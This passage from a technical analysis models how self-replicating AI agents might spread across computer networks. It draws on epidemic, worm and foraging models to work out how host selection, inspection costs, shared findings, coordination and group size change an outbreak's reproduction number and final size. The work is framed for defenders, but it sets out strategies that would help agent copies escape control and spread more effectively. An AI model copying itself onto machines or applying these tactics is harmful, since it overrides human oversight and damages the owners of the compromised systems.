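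The worm and malaria factors are the same quantity. For the worm, β = 1 + CV², where CV is the coefficient of variation of the number of vulnerable machines per block. In both cases, the same unevenness increases spread in two ways. A worm that searches nearby spreads faster because crowded blocks contain more infected machines and because attempts within them succeed more often.

An analyst who applied the malaria factor to an AI agent's attempts would usually overestimate R. Trying a host more often makes a copy more likely to occupy that host, but does not let the copy make more attempts of its own. If every host has a success rate of 0.1 and every copy makes eight attempts, R is 0.8 however unevenly the agent divides its attempts. In the model of host choice, choosing hosts raises R only if the agent favours hosts that are better in some way.

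### When the preferred host is a poor one

Miller and Huppert (2013), in *The Effects of Host Diversity on Vector-Borne Disease*, work out what happens when hosts differ in quality as well as in how much an insect likes them. Their model has two host species and one insect species that makes a fixed number of bites. Let x be the share of animals that belong to the less preferred species, λ the insect's preference for the other species, and γ the ability of that preferred species to transmit the disease, relative to the less preferred one. Compared with a community that contains only the less preferred species, R is multiplied by

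[x + γλ²(1 − x)] / [x + λ(1 − x)]²

The numerator contains λ² because the preference affects both catching and passing on the infection. The denominator keeps the total number of bites fixed.

The table shows this formula's results for equal numbers of the two species, with R set to 1 for a community containing only the less preferred species.

| Transmission ability of preferred species | R with no preference | R with threefold preference |
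|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 2.0 | 1.50 | 2.38 |

A threefold preference for a species that transmits only a fifth as well lowers R considerably. A preference for a slightly worse host can still raise R, because concentrating the bites raises R by more than the poorer transmission lowers it. In this example, the preference lowers R only if the preferred species transmits less than 60% as well as the other. By contrast, in the simple case of the R* calculation, an AI agent that moves attempts to a type with a lower within-type reproduction number always lowers R if copies follow the same rule on every host.

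Miller and Huppert mainly study how R depends on the mix of host species. If insects have no preference, or prefer a host that transmits poorly enough, R is highest when the better transmitter is the only species, so adding another species dilutes the disease. If they prefer the better transmitter, R can be highest when both species are present. Miller and Huppert call this diversity amplification, and it occurs in more than half of the range of preferences and transmission abilities they plot.

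Removing some of the preferred hosts can therefore raise R. Suppose that both species transmit equally well and insects have a threefold preference for one of them. If that species falls from half of all animals to a quarter, R rises from 1.25 to 1.33, because each remaining animal receives more bites. Using insect repellent on part of a population can have a similar effect. An AI agent's attempts may also succeed when it redirects them to unprotected computers, but this does not make each copy there produce more new copies, so this way of raising R is specific to insects.

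### A 2026 study of specialised mosquitoes

*Ecological specialization in vectors alters transmission thresholds and endemic dynamics* (Althouse, 2026) seems at first to show a large gain from choice. It models a virus that two mosquito species carry between two host species. Each mosquito species mainly bites one of the hosts. The study compares two common formulas for the infection rate, one for mosquitoes that home in on their preferred hosts and one for opportunistic mosquitoes that are distracted by other animals.

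With the same parameters, R was twice as high for the mosquitoes that homed in on hosts, and in some cases only their R was above 1. Althouse also placed the dengue virus that circulates among monkeys near Kédougou in Senegal on the map of results. Field surveys suggested about 2,500 African green monkeys, 1,500 patas monkeys and 25,000 mosquitoes in an area of 1,000 square kilometres. In this range, the two versions of the model made markedly different predictions.

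But the difference in R came from the number of bites, not from which species were bitten. Both versions split bites between the host species in the same proportions. The opportunistic version divides the biting rate by the total number of hosts, while the other divides it by a weighted number that consists almost entirely of preferred hosts. In the main simulations, which had 1,000 animals of each species, mosquitoes in the opportunistic version therefore made half as many bites, which halved R. When Althouse adjusted the biting rates so that mosquitoes made the same number of bites in both versions, the difference in R disappeared.

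The study is therefore not evidence that better targeting doubles R, but it does show how easily a comparison of choice policies can mislead. If a selective agent in an experiment also makes more attempts than a blind one, its higher R may come from the extra attempts. In practice, a selective agent might well make fewer attempts, because comparing hosts takes time.

### How far the comparison holds

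Althouse treats a mosquito's host choice as a result of ecology, and describes how smell, temperature and an animal's defensive behaviour affect it. The mosquito's preference did not evolve to maximise the spread of the virus it carries. There are exceptions, such as malaria parasites, which can make infected hosts more attractive to mosquitoes. But in one experiment that Althouse cites, Asian tiger mosquitoes did not feed preferentially on monkeys with virus in their blood. Natural preferences can therefore lower R for long periods without anything correcting them. An agent that was trying to spread and could measure its results would have a reason to abandon a preference that lowered R, but an agent that chose computers for another purpose, such as finishing a task quickly, might keep it.

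Worms are closer to AI agents because the people who wrote the worms wanted them to spread, but the worm models test only an easy kind of choice. In these models, every infected machine makes attempts at the same rate and stays infected for the same length of time, so at the start of an outbreak, targeting the most crowded network is also the best long-term choice. The models cannot show whether an agent would make the harder choices well in the example with low-compute and GPU hosts, where aiming for the most immediate copies made the spread die out.

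People who wrote worms also fixed the weights before release. Chen and colleagues studied an idealised worm that adjusts its balance of local and random attempts as networks fill up, but they considered it difficult to build because infected machines would have to exchange a lot of information. Exchanging information is less of an obstacle for AI agents. In the network of 33 hosts that Guan and colleagues built, copies already told each other which targets remained.

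In the worm models, updating speeds up infection much less than targeting does. For the Witty-like worm, proportional weighting with 256 blocks cut the time to infect 90% of machines from 46.3 minutes to 6.6, and continual updating cut it further to 4.2. Chen and colleagues likewise found that a worm with ordinary local preference could spread nearly as fast as their idealised worm.

Updating could matter most when defenders change the network during the outbreak, which these models leave out. In the first two-type example, protecting half of the type-2 hosts brought R below 1 when copies kept to a fixed pattern, as a worm with fixed weights must, but not when they redirected their failed attempts.

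## Allowing for search costs and mistaken choices

An agent reaches the R* of 2.4 in the invented population only if it spends no time searching for GPU servers and never mistakes another machine for one. In Palisade's simulator, which had an unlimited supply of targets, Opus produced 13,000 copies within twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. But in a real network most machines are poor hosts, and a copy has to spend time identifying the good ones.

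### The cost of searching

Suppose that a copy inspects hosts at random until it finds a GPU server, and only then makes an attempt. Let c be the cost of inspecting one host, measured in attempts. If a copy can inspect 100 hosts in the time that one attempt takes, c is 0.01. When GPU servers make up a share q of all hosts, a copy inspects 1/q hosts on average to find one, so each attempt takes as long as 1 + c/q attempts did before. The copy lasts no longer than it used to and therefore makes fewer attempts:

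R = R_C/(1 + c/q)

Here R_C is the within-type reproduction number of GPU servers, which is 2.4, and q is 0.02.

| Inspection cost, c | Hosts inspected in the time of one attempt | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 2.40 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.60 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 1.20 |
| 0.028 | 36 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.69 |

R falls below 1 once c exceeds q(R_C − 1), or 0.028. If GPU servers were half as common, the threshold would be 0.014. Scarcity of suitable hosts therefore gives a network some protection, but only against agents that take appreciable time to inspect hosts.

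The formula assumes that time limits what a copy can do. If defenders remove copies mainly because they notice failed attempts, inspections use up less of a copy's life, and an analyst who calculated c from time alone would underestimate R.

### Mistaking one host for another

Now suppose that inspection is free but unreliable. The agent recognises 90% of GPU servers and mistakes 5% of other machines for them. The other machines outnumber GPU servers by 49 to 1, so even a 5% error rate produces many mistaken choices. The table shows the results for 10,000 inspected hosts.

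| Host type | Hosts inspected | Taken for GPU servers | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hardened servers | 7,000 | 350 | 52.2% |
| B: ordinary servers | 2,800 | 140 | 20.9% |
| C: neglected GPU servers | 200 | 180 | 26.9% |
| Total | 10,000 | 670 | 100% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answer as the table for the chance that a machine the agent takes for a GPU server really is one:

(0.9 × 0.02)/(0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.018/0.067 = 0.27

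Nearly three attempts in four go to the wrong machines. Weighting the within-type reproduction numbers by the shares of attempts gives

R = 0.522 × 0.2 + 0.209 × 0.5 + 0.269 × 2.4 = 0.85

so the spread dies out. If the agent mistook only 2% of other machines, it would make 376 attempts per 10,000 inspections, and 180 of them (48%) would be on GPU servers. R would then be 1.30.

One formula covers both errors and inspection costs. Let q_i be the share of hosts that belong to type i, and a_i the chance that the agent makes an attempt on a type-i host after inspecting it. Then

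R = Σ q_i a_i R_i/(c + Σ q_i a_i)

If 2% of choices are mistaken, the numerator is 0.0488 and the denominator is 0.0376 before adding the inspection cost. An inspection cost of 0.01 gives a reproduction number of 0.0488/0.0476, or 1.03, and a cost of 0.02 gives 0.0488/0.0576, or 0.85. The reproduction number stays above 1 with either the errors or the higher cost alone, but falls below 1 with both.

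Rearranging the formula shows that R is above 1 when

Σ q_i a_i (R_i − 1) > c

GPU servers contribute 0.018 × 1.4 = 0.0252 to the left side. If the agent mistakes a share f of the other machines for GPU servers, those machines subtract f × (0.70 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.5), or 0.7f. If inspection is free, R therefore falls below 1 when f exceeds 0.0252/0.7, or 3.6%.

Overlooking a GPU server harms the agent much less than mistaking another machine for one. With no inspection cost, an agent that overlooked half of the GPU servers but made no other mistakes would still have an R of 2.4, because it would inspect more hosts. An agent may therefore gain from being stricter when the inspection cost is low. With no inspection cost, one that recognised 50% of GPU servers and mistook 0.5% of other machines for them would have an R of 1.70, compared with 1.30 for the agent that recognises 90% and mistakes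 2%. At an inspection cost of 0.02, the stricter agent would have the lower R, at 0.73 compared with 0.85.

### When to accept a poorer host

If searching takes a lot of resources, an agent might do better to settle for an ordinary server. Predators face the same decision with prey. In *Optimal foraging*, Charnov (1976) built a simple model of which prey a predator should take when it meets them at random, and compared the model with the behaviour of a praying mantis.

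Cressman, Křivan and colleagues (2014), in *Game-Theoretic Methods for Functional Response and Optimal Foraging Behavior*, write a predator's rate of energy gain as the average energy from one search divided by the average time that the search and any meal take. This is the formula for R above, with energy in place of R_i and eating time in place of the time for an attempt. To maximize this rate, a predator should always take the prey that gives the most energy per minute of eating. It should always take the poorer prey too if eating it brings in energy faster than searching for and eating the better prey alone, and otherwise never take it. Whether to take the poorer prey therefore depends on how often the predator meets the better prey, not on how often it meets the poorer one.

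The agent should accept an ordinary server only if R_B, which is 0.5, exceeds 2.4/(1 + c/0.02), which is true when c is above 0.076. An agent that accepts both ordinary and GPU servers has an R of 0.188/(c + 0.30). Once c passes about 0.27, this is lower than the 0.328 of blind spread, so the agent should stop inspecting hosts.

All of these changes happen after R has fallen to 0.5 or less. An agent with an R above 1 never gains by accepting a host type whose within-type reproduction number, R_i, is below 1. So if blind spread dies out, an analyst can check whether choice could push R above 1 by adding up q_i(R_i − 1) over only the types with R_i above 1 and comparing the total with c.

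Real searchers follow the rule only roughly. Krebs, Erichsen and colleagues (1977), in *Optimal prey selection in the Great Tit*, offered birds profitable and unprofitable pieces of mealworm on a moving belt. When profitable pieces were common enough, the birds ignored the unprofitable ones, however many went past. But they became selective gradually rather than in a single step, perhaps because they kept sampling to find out what was available. Berec, Křivan and Berec (2003), in *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?*, presented prey in random order so that the birds could not predict the next item. The birds took the better prey 95% of the time, but in 77% of cases their response to the poorer prey did not differ statistically from always attacking it.

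The same weakness would greatly reduce an agent's R. At an inspection cost of 0.01, R is 1.60 for an agent that accepts only GPU servers and 0.61 for one that also accepts every ordinary server it meets.

An agent could also fail to discover that inspection is worthwhile. Cressman and colleagues study a predator that can either attack immediately or spend extra time identifying its prey. In their numerical example, the two kinds of prey are equally common, and the better kind gives twice the energy and takes half as long to eat. Identification is worthwhile only if it takes less than a sixth of the time needed to search one place. Even then, attacking all prey immediately can look like the best option, because doing better takes two changes. A blind agent in the invented population faces the same problem. R falls slightly if the agent starts inspecting hosts but still attempts all of them,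 and stays the same if it decides to skip poor hosts but never inspects any. Making both changes at an inspection cost of 0.01 raises R from 0.328 to 1.60.

Cressman and colleagues show that learning processes that work like evolution eventually escape this trap. The change that makes no difference on its own can become common by chance, and the other change then becomes beneficial. Defenders should therefore not assume that an agent that starts blind will stay blind.

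### Soft choice

Gradual or partial preferences need a rule somewhere between blind spread and perfect choice. A common one is the logit rule, under which the share of attempts on type i is

p_i = q_i e^(θR_i)/Σ_k q_k e^(θR_k)

The number θ measures how sharply the agent distinguishes between hosts. Setting θ = 0 gives blind spread, and as θ grows the agent concentrates on the best type. The rule also describes an agent that always picks the host it thinks best but misjudges each one by a random amount. Larger misjudgements correspond to a lower θ.

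| Sharpness, θ | Share of attempts on GPU servers | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 14% | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 32% | 0.99 |
| 2 | 57% | 1.52 |
| 3 | 91% | 2.22 |

These figures leave out inspection costs. Much as with fixed weights, R passes 1 when about a third of attempts go to GPU servers, which happens just above θ = 1.5.

Chen and Ji (2005), in *A Self-Learning Worm Using Importance Scanning*, use a similar rule for worms. They weight each network by its share of vulnerable machines raised to a power n, so a larger n makes the worm favor networks with larger shares more strongly. In their simulations, the worm spread faster at first with n = 2 than with n = 1/2, and only this early phase matters for R. Later it spread more slowly with n = 2, and n = 1/2 reached 99% of the machines soonest.

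Sharper choice always raises R here because the agent compares the right quantity. It can lower R if the agent instead applies the logit rule to its immediate number of copies. In the earlier example with low-compute and GPU hosts, if the two types are equally common, R rises from 1.05 under blind spread to about 1.08 at moderate sharpness, then falls towards 0.9 as choice becomes sharper still. R falls because a sharper agent makes fewer random mistakes, and those mistakes keep some copies on the hosts that matter for later generations.

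### What information is worth to a growing population

In *The fitness value of information*, Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010) prove that a cue carrying I bits of information can multiply a biological population's long-run growth factor by at most 2^I. They measure a cue by its mutual information, the average amount by which it reduces uncertainty. One bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. The limit does not depend on how much better the right choice is than the wrong one.

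In another invented example, there are two equally good host types, and in every generation defenders pick one at random and close it across the whole network. A copy makes 2.4 new copies if it aims only at the open type and none if it aims only at the closed type. Without a cue, copies do best by dividing their attempts evenly, and the population grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation. A cue that always identified the open type would carry one bit of information and double the growth factor to 2.4.

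A cue that is right 80% of the time carries only 0.28 bits of information. If every copy sees the same cue, the best growth factor is 1.2 × 2^0.28, or 1.46, and copies reach it by directing 80% of their attempts at the host type the cue indicates. If they always followed the cue, the average growth factor would be 1.92, but the first wrong cue would end the spread, and the chance of at least one wrong cue in ten generations is 89%. Rivoire and Leibler (2010), in *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments*, compare this to a gambler who bets everything on the horse with the best average return and almost certainly goes bankrupt.

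The limit holds only under the conditions that Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues assume: all individuals face the same environment in each generation, that environment is drawn afresh each time, and everyone sees the same cue. The population gains the full amount only if it can match its bets to the probabilities.

Rivoire and Leibler show that the population can exceed the limit when individuals see different cues. If each copy has its own independent cue that is right 80% of the time, about 80% of copies in a large population choose correctly in every generation. They can all follow their cues completely, and the population grows by a factor of 1.92 without the risk that one mistake wipes it out. Kobayashi and Sughiyama (2019), in *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells*, prove that on average an individually sensed signal is always worth more than its mutual information,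 because selection favours the individuals that happened to sense it well.

Information has diminishing returns in this case. The 0.28 bits in each copy's cue raise the growth factor from 1.2 to 1.92, while the remaining 0.72 bits would raise it only to 2.4. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025) finds the same pattern in a model with two environments. An agent with crude knowledge of its surroundings may therefore already have much of the benefit.

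Choosing among host types breaks the conditions in another way. In an earlier paper, also called *The fitness value of information*, Bergstrom and Lachmann distinguish risks that strike everyone at once, such as drought, from risks that individuals face separately, such as predators. They analyse only the first kind. Differences between hosts are mostly of the second kind, since one copy may meet a GPU server while another meets a hardened one.

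Applying the limit anyway would badly underestimate the agent's R. Learning the type of one randomly chosen host in the three-type population provides 0.99 bits, which would allow R to rise from 0.328 to at most 0.65. If recognition is perfect and searching carries no penalty, R rises to 2.4, because a copy can look at 50 hosts before it makes an attempt. The limit is useful for changes that affect the whole network at once, such as a patch that reaches every server of one type.

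### Sharing findings

Copies that share findings, as those in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* did, can spread the cost of a search over several attempts. If each GPU server that a copy finds serves k attempts instead of one, the formula becomes

R = R_C/(1 + c/(kq))

Occupying a GPU server in the invented population takes 2.5 attempts on average, if attempts are independent. If copies pass on the server's location until one of them succeeds, k is 2.5 and the spread can continue at inspection costs of up to 0.07, instead of 0.028. At an inspection cost of 0.05, R rises from 0.69 to 1.20. A single copy could also keep trying the same server, but defenders may remove the copy before it succeeds.

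Other copies can also use one copy's discovery to decide where to look, and it helps them more when good hosts occur together. Eliassen (2009) describes two species of parasitic wasp that ignore their recent experience when their hosts are evenly distributed. When hosts are clumped, one of the species adjusts its search after each encounter, because finding one host suggests that others are near. If a fifth of the machines around a known GPU server were also GPU servers, q would be 0.2 there, and inspecting a machine would be worthwhile at a cost of up to 0.28 instead of 0.028.

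Pooling observations also makes estimates more accurate. Chen and Ji show that when a worm estimates the distribution of vulnerable machines among networks, its expected squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of infected machines it has observed, so a hundred observations give about a hundredth of the squared error of one.

But an agent that has to learn everything by trial may die out before it has enough observations. A first copy on a GPU server makes six attempts. Under blind spread, it and its descendants make about nine, which together reach an average of 0.18 GPU servers. For the related problem of keeping total costs low in a branching process, Hahn and colleagues prove that a learner can find the best policy without knowing the model, but the guarantee applies only as the number of trials grows without limit. An agent is more dangerous if it already knows,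 from its training or from the person who deployed it, which machines tend to be good hosts.

Sharing conclusions is not the same as sharing observations. If every copy in the 80% example adopted one copy's cue, the best growth factor would fall from 1.92 to 1.46, because all copies would be wrong together. If they pooled 25 independent cues and followed the majority, they would be right more than 99.9% of the time. (A defender who plants false findings on purpose, as with decoy hosts, would exploit the first kind of sharing.)

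### When findings go out of date

Hosts change after a copy has inspected them. Suppose that c is 0.02, so that R is 1.20 when copies act on fresh findings. By the time they act, a share u of the GPU servers they found have become hardened servers, while others have appeared elsewhere and kept the total at 2%. R is then

(2.4 − 2.2u)/2

which drops below 1 when more than 18% of the findings are out of date. If defenders hardened 10% of the known GPU servers each day, this would take about two days. Copies could inspect each server again just before making an attempt, which would raise the limit to 27% and give them about one more day. It would not give them more than that because the time they spent finding the changed servers is already lost. Shared findings save inspections but tend to be older, so an agent gains less from sharing in a network that changes quickly.

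Slow adjustment creates a similar delay. In Getty and Krebs' *Lagging partial preference for cryptic prey*, great tits responded to unpredictable changes in the mix of prey by changing how often they attacked. The changes were in the right direction but lagged behind, because the birds' behaviour fitted average conditions over several hours, including part of the previous day. An agent that averages over a long history would also keep targeting a host type for some time after defenders had protected it. Giving more weight to recent results would shorten the delay but make the agent's estimates noisier.

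### What defenders can measure

Defenders can measure the network better than they can measure an agent they have never seen.

| Quantity | How defenders can estimate it | Cautious assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Share of good hosts, q | Inventory, though neglected machines are the likeliest to be missing from it | Highest plausible share |
| Speed at which hosts change | Maintenance records | Slowest plausible speed |
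| Inspection cost, c | Timing a known agent in a test network | Zero, unless the network enforces a minimum |
| Recognition errors | Testing a known agent on hosts of known type | None |
| Sharpness of choice, θ | Fitting the logit rule to a known agent's attempts | No upper limit |
| Attempts per finding, k | Records of repeated attempts by different copies | As many as it takes to occupy the host |

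If inspecting hosts takes no time or resources and the agent makes no errors, R* returns to its original value of 2.4. Tests of a known agent can justify a lower estimate for that agent, but a later agent may inspect hosts faster or recognise them better.

The inspection cost, c, is the only property of the agent that defenders can partly set. If an attempt takes an hour and the network limits each machine to 30 new contacts an hour, c cannot be lower than 0.033. R is then at most 0.90 for copies that search separately. If copies pass each GPU server on to other copies until one occupies it, R can still reach 1.44, and defenders would have to lower the limit to about 14 new contacts an hour to bring R below 1.

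## Allowing for favoured hosts running out

In the invented population, R* would be 2.4 whether the network had 20 neglected GPU servers or 2,000, because it describes growth while unoccupied GPU servers are plentiful. GPU servers make up 2% of hosts, so a network of 10,000 hosts has 200. If one copy's descendants kept multiplying by 2.4 each generation, they would need more than 10,000 hosts within ten generations, but the GPU servers would run out in about six. The size of an outbreak therefore depends on how many favoured hosts there are, whether copies waste attempts on hosts that already have a copy, and which hosts they try once the favoured ones run out.

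### How far copies fill the favoured type

Suppose every copy targets only GPU servers, chooses them at random and cannot tell which ones other copies have already taken. Suppose also that defenders fix each server when they remove a copy, so no copy can take it again. Once copies have taken a share x of the GPU servers, only a share 1 − x of their attempts reach one that can still be taken, and the average number of new copies per copy falls from 2.4 to 2.4(1 − x). That average reaches 1 when x is 1 − 1/2.4, or 58%, which is about 117 servers.

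Growth stops there, but the outbreak does not. Dozens of copies are still active and continue to make new ones, though fewer in each generation. Bizzotto, Ball and Britton (2026), in *Bounds on R0 and final epidemic size*, give the standard equation for the share τ of hosts that an outbreak eventually reaches:

1 − τ = e^(−Rτ)

The left side is the share of hosts that escape. The right side is the chance that a host escapes if it faces an average of Rτ attempts that would succeed on a free host. With R = 2.4, τ is 88%, or 176 servers. (This equals the chance that a first copy on a GPU server starts lasting spread, because both satisfy the same equation.)

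Copies avoid this waste if they tell one another which servers they have taken, as the agents in the 33-host network did by reserving targets. Each copy then still makes 2.4 others until hardly any free GPU servers remain. The table shows average numbers for an outbreak that starts with one copy on a GPU server.

| Generation | New copies, no coordination | Servers taken so far | New copies, with coordination | Servers taken so far |
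|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 24 | 46 | 33 | 56 |
| 5 | 39 | 85 | 80 | 136 |
| 6 | 43 | 128 | 64 | 200 |
| 7 | 29 | 157 | 0 | 200 |
| 8 | 13 | 170 | 0 | 200 |
| 10 | 1 | 175 | 0 | 200 |

Without coordination, the growth factor falls from 1.6 in the fifth generation to 1.1 in the sixth and 0.7 in the seventh. A defender who introduced a new measure around the fifth generation could easily credit it with a decline that would have happened anyway. With coordination, growth barely slows before the servers run out.

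Coordinated copies can take over every GPU server only if finding the last free ones takes little effort. If copies have to search the whole network for each free GPU server, and inspecting a host takes 1% of the effort of an attempt, R falls to 1 when they have taken 64% of the GPU servers. If inspecting a host takes 2%, R falls to 1 when they have taken 29%.

The estimate also assumes that an attempt on a GPU server fails by chance, so a later attempt on the same server may succeed. A success rate of 0.4 could instead mean that 40% of GPU servers are vulnerable and attempts on the rest always fail. Copies could then take at most 80 servers, or about 70 without coordination, although R would start at 2.4 in both cases. Real networks probably lie in between. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, success rates varied too widely between hosts for chance alone to explain.

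### Spill-over onto ordinary servers

When no free GPU servers are left, the copies on them can turn to ordinary servers, where each founds 0.6 copies on average in its six attempts. Each of these starts a chain that dies out, because a copy on an ordinary server makes only 0.5 others. The mean size of a chain, counting its first copy, is

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2

If all 200 copies on GPU servers turn to ordinary servers, they add 200 × 0.6 × 2 = 240 hosts. In general, when copies fill a favoured type C with H hosts and then turn to a type B that cannot sustain spread, the outbreak reaches about

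H × [1 + m_C s_B/(1 − R_B)]

hosts. That gives 440 here, or 4.4% of the network.

This figure is an upper limit, because it counts six attempts on ordinary servers for every copy, even though some of those attempts are used to fill the GPU servers. The 200 copies on GPU servers make about 1,200 attempts, and about 500 of these go to filling the GPU servers, at 2.5 attempts per server. The remaining 700 put 70 copies on ordinary servers, and those copies and their descendants reach 140 hosts. Adding the 200 GPU servers gives a better estimate of 340 hosts for the whole outbreak.

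Ordinary servers also begin to run out, though this matters little here. Bizzotto and colleagues extend the final-size equation to a type that receives a pressure γ from outside:

t = 1 − e^(−R_B t − γ)

With R_B = 0.5 and 120 founders spread over 2,800 servers, t is 7.9%, so the spill-over falls from 240 hosts to about 221.

A modest change in R_B has a much larger effect. If copies on ordinary servers lasted for nine attempts instead of five, R_B would be 0.9 and the mean chain would have ten copies instead of two. The same 120 founders would lead to 1,200 hosts on the simple calculation and about 560 after allowing for depletion. R* would still be 2.4. An analyst predicting the size of an outbreak should therefore measure the second-best host type almost as carefully as the best.

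All these totals assume that copies cannot retake cleaned hosts. If defenders remove copies but leave the weakness in place, the outbreak has no final size. Without coordination, copies settle at 58% of the GPU servers, where each copy replaces itself once before defenders remove it. With coordination, copies keep nearly all 200 GPU servers occupied. Replacing a lost copy takes 2.5 attempts, which leaves each copy 3.5 attempts for ordinary servers. Copies on the GPU servers then take over about 140 ordinary servers every generation, instead of 140 in total. If a generation lasts a week, fixing the GPU servers a month late would let copies take over roughly 560 more ordinary servers.

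### How choosers spread out as returns fall

Coordinated copies can simply leave a host type when it is full, because their returns stay high until then. Copies that cannot tell which hosts are free get gradually lower returns as the type fills, so they have to decide when a poorer type has become the better target.

Fretwell and Lucas (1969), in *On territorial behavior and other factors influencing habitat distribution in birds*, introduced a model of this decision called the ideal free distribution. The animals are "ideal" because they know the quality of every habitat, and "free" because they can settle in any of them at no cost. Křivan, Cressman and Schneider (2008), in *The ideal free distribution*, write the return in habitat i as

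V_i = B_i − h_i(m_i)

where B_i is the return in an empty habitat, m_i is the density of animals there, and h_i is the loss from crowding. The first arrivals all choose the best habitat. As it fills, the return falls until it matches that of the second-best habitat when empty, and later arrivals use both. The third-best joins when returns in the first two have fallen to its level. At every stage all occupied habitats give the same return and no empty one would give more, so no animal can gain by moving.

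For copies, the return on an attempt is the number of further attempts it leads to, which is R_i multiplied by the share of type-i hosts still free. This return starts at 2.4 for GPU servers and 0.5 for ordinary servers. If x is the share of GPU servers that copies have taken, the two returns are equal when 2.4(1 − x) = 0.5, which gives x = 79%. Choosers that follow the rule therefore send every attempt to GPU servers for about seven generations. In the eighth, nearly all attempts go to ordinary servers and produce about 17 new copies there, and the next two generations produce about nine and four. Hardened servers have a return of 0.2, so they would become worthwhile only after copies had taken 92% of the GPU servers and 60% of the ordinary ones. The outbreak ends long before that.

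An outbreak confined to one host type would move to another as available hosts of the first type ran out. The copies' preferences would not have changed, and defenders need not have done anything. Because depletion alone can redirect attempts, an experiment that tests for choice by protecting GPU servers halfway through should include a comparison run without the protection.

The order of events would be more dangerous if ordinary servers could sustain spread. With an R_B of 1.2, copies would start moving to ordinary servers when half of the GPU servers were gone and the number of copies was still growing. The outbreak would reach at least 31% of ordinary servers.

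Bizzotto and colleagues also find the largest outbreak that any mixing pattern can produce when an analyst knows only how many infectious contacts each type makes. Adjusted for success rates that depend on the target, their calculation gives a maximum of about 191 in the invented network for copies that cannot recognise taken hosts. Moving when returns are equal produces an outbreak almost that large.

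| Behaviour of copies | GPU servers taken | Ordinary servers taken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination, GPU servers only | 176 | 0 | 176 |
| No coordination, moving when returns are equal | 158 | 33 | 191 |
| Coordination, with six attempts per copy in all | 200 | 140 | 340 |
| Coordination, with six further attempts on ordinary servers | 200 | 240 | 440 |

Coordinating so that agents know which hosts are taken adds about 150 hosts here, while moving at the best time adds 15.

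The ideal free distribution describes individuals that each seek their own best return, and Křivan and colleagues stress that it does not maximise the average return. In their example, two habitats give returns of 1 − m₁/20 and 2(1 − m₂/10), where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of animals in each. If ten animals choose freely, four settle in the first habitat and six in the second, and all get 0.8. If two of the six moved to the first habitat, the average would rise to 0.9, but animals in the first would get 0.7 and those in the second 1.2. Animals would then move back to the second habitat, and the average would fall again. Copies that pursue a common goal would have no such reason to move back, so the free-choice outcome may underestimate the average return they can achieve.

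Ecologists still disagree about how well the theory fits real animals. Křivan and colleagues report that a simple version predicts where house flies gather to mate and how fish divide themselves between two feeders, but that researchers have applied it to many systems that violate its assumptions. Copies may violate them too, since they use resources to move between network segments and their information goes out of date.

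### When numbers help

So far, each additional copy has made things harder for the others, but copies that collaborate could make things easier for each other. In ecology, a population shows an Allee effect if its members do better at higher densities. The effect is named after Warder Clyde Allee, who found in the 1930s that goldfish survived longer in groups. Knipl and Röst (2016), in *Spatially heterogeneous populations with mixed negative and positive local density dependence*, distinguish a weak Allee effect, under which a small population grows slowly, from a strong one, under which it shrinks unless it starts above a threshold.

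Crawley and Tanaka published a model in October 2026 in which AI agents have a strong Allee effect. Instead of making separate attempts, as in the simplest version, N agents work together on one attempt in each interval of length τ (here a length of time), and the joint attempt succeeds with probability p(N). The population changes according to

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

where κ is now the number of agents added per existing agent after a success and μ is again the fraction lost in each interval. The population grows if p(N) exceeds p_crit = μ/κ.

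To obtain p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. They assume that each further level of the tree costs several times as much work as the last, and that going deeper by one level resolves a constant fraction of the cases that still fail. If useful work is proportional to the number of agents, then

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

where p_ref is the success rate of a tested group of N_ref agents, and β is the collaboration gain. Setting p(N) equal to p_crit gives the critical population:

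N_crit = N_ref [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 10%, but growth requires 20%. The collaboration gain is 0.035, so doubling the population reduces the failure rate by only 2.4%. The critical population is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463. A group of 400 would therefore decline and a group of 500 would grow, even though the agents in both groups are equally capable.

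The threshold of 463 is an illustration, not a forecast, because small changes in the inputs change it greatly. If agents disappeared 25% faster, p_crit would be 0.25 and the threshold about 2,900. Crawley and Tanaka also fitted β to OpenAI's published results for groups of one, four and 16 agents on a test of producing working exploits for known software flaws. They found values from 0.025 to 0.069, which give thresholds from about 1,800 down to 88 if everything else is unchanged. Each fit uses three group sizes, and the test did not involve adding agents to a population.

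Whether a population can grow also depends on the shape of the curve beyond 16 agents. If a shared bottleneck limits useful work, the threshold in one variant rises to 550, and no population can grow with a collaboration gain below about 0.026. If agents in large groups interfere with each other, growth is possible only between about 761 and 2,610 agents.

Two features of the model probably make takeoff look easier than it would be. The first is that a joint success adds agents in proportion to the number already there. This is reasonable if the success opens a way in that every agent can use. But if it gave access to only a fixed number of machines, the number of agents added per existing agent would eventually fall as the population grew.

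The formula also compares expected gains with expected losses, which can mislead when the whole population depends on one shared attempt in each interval. Suppose that κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, so the population either grows by 80% or shrinks by 20% in each interval. At a success rate of 20%, its expected size stays level, but a typical run shrinks because a few lucky runs raise the average. A typical run grows only when the success rate exceeds 27.5%, which requires nearly 7,800 agents. With κ and μ a tenth as large, a typical run needs about 615 agents to grow.

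### Whether a small niche could reach the threshold

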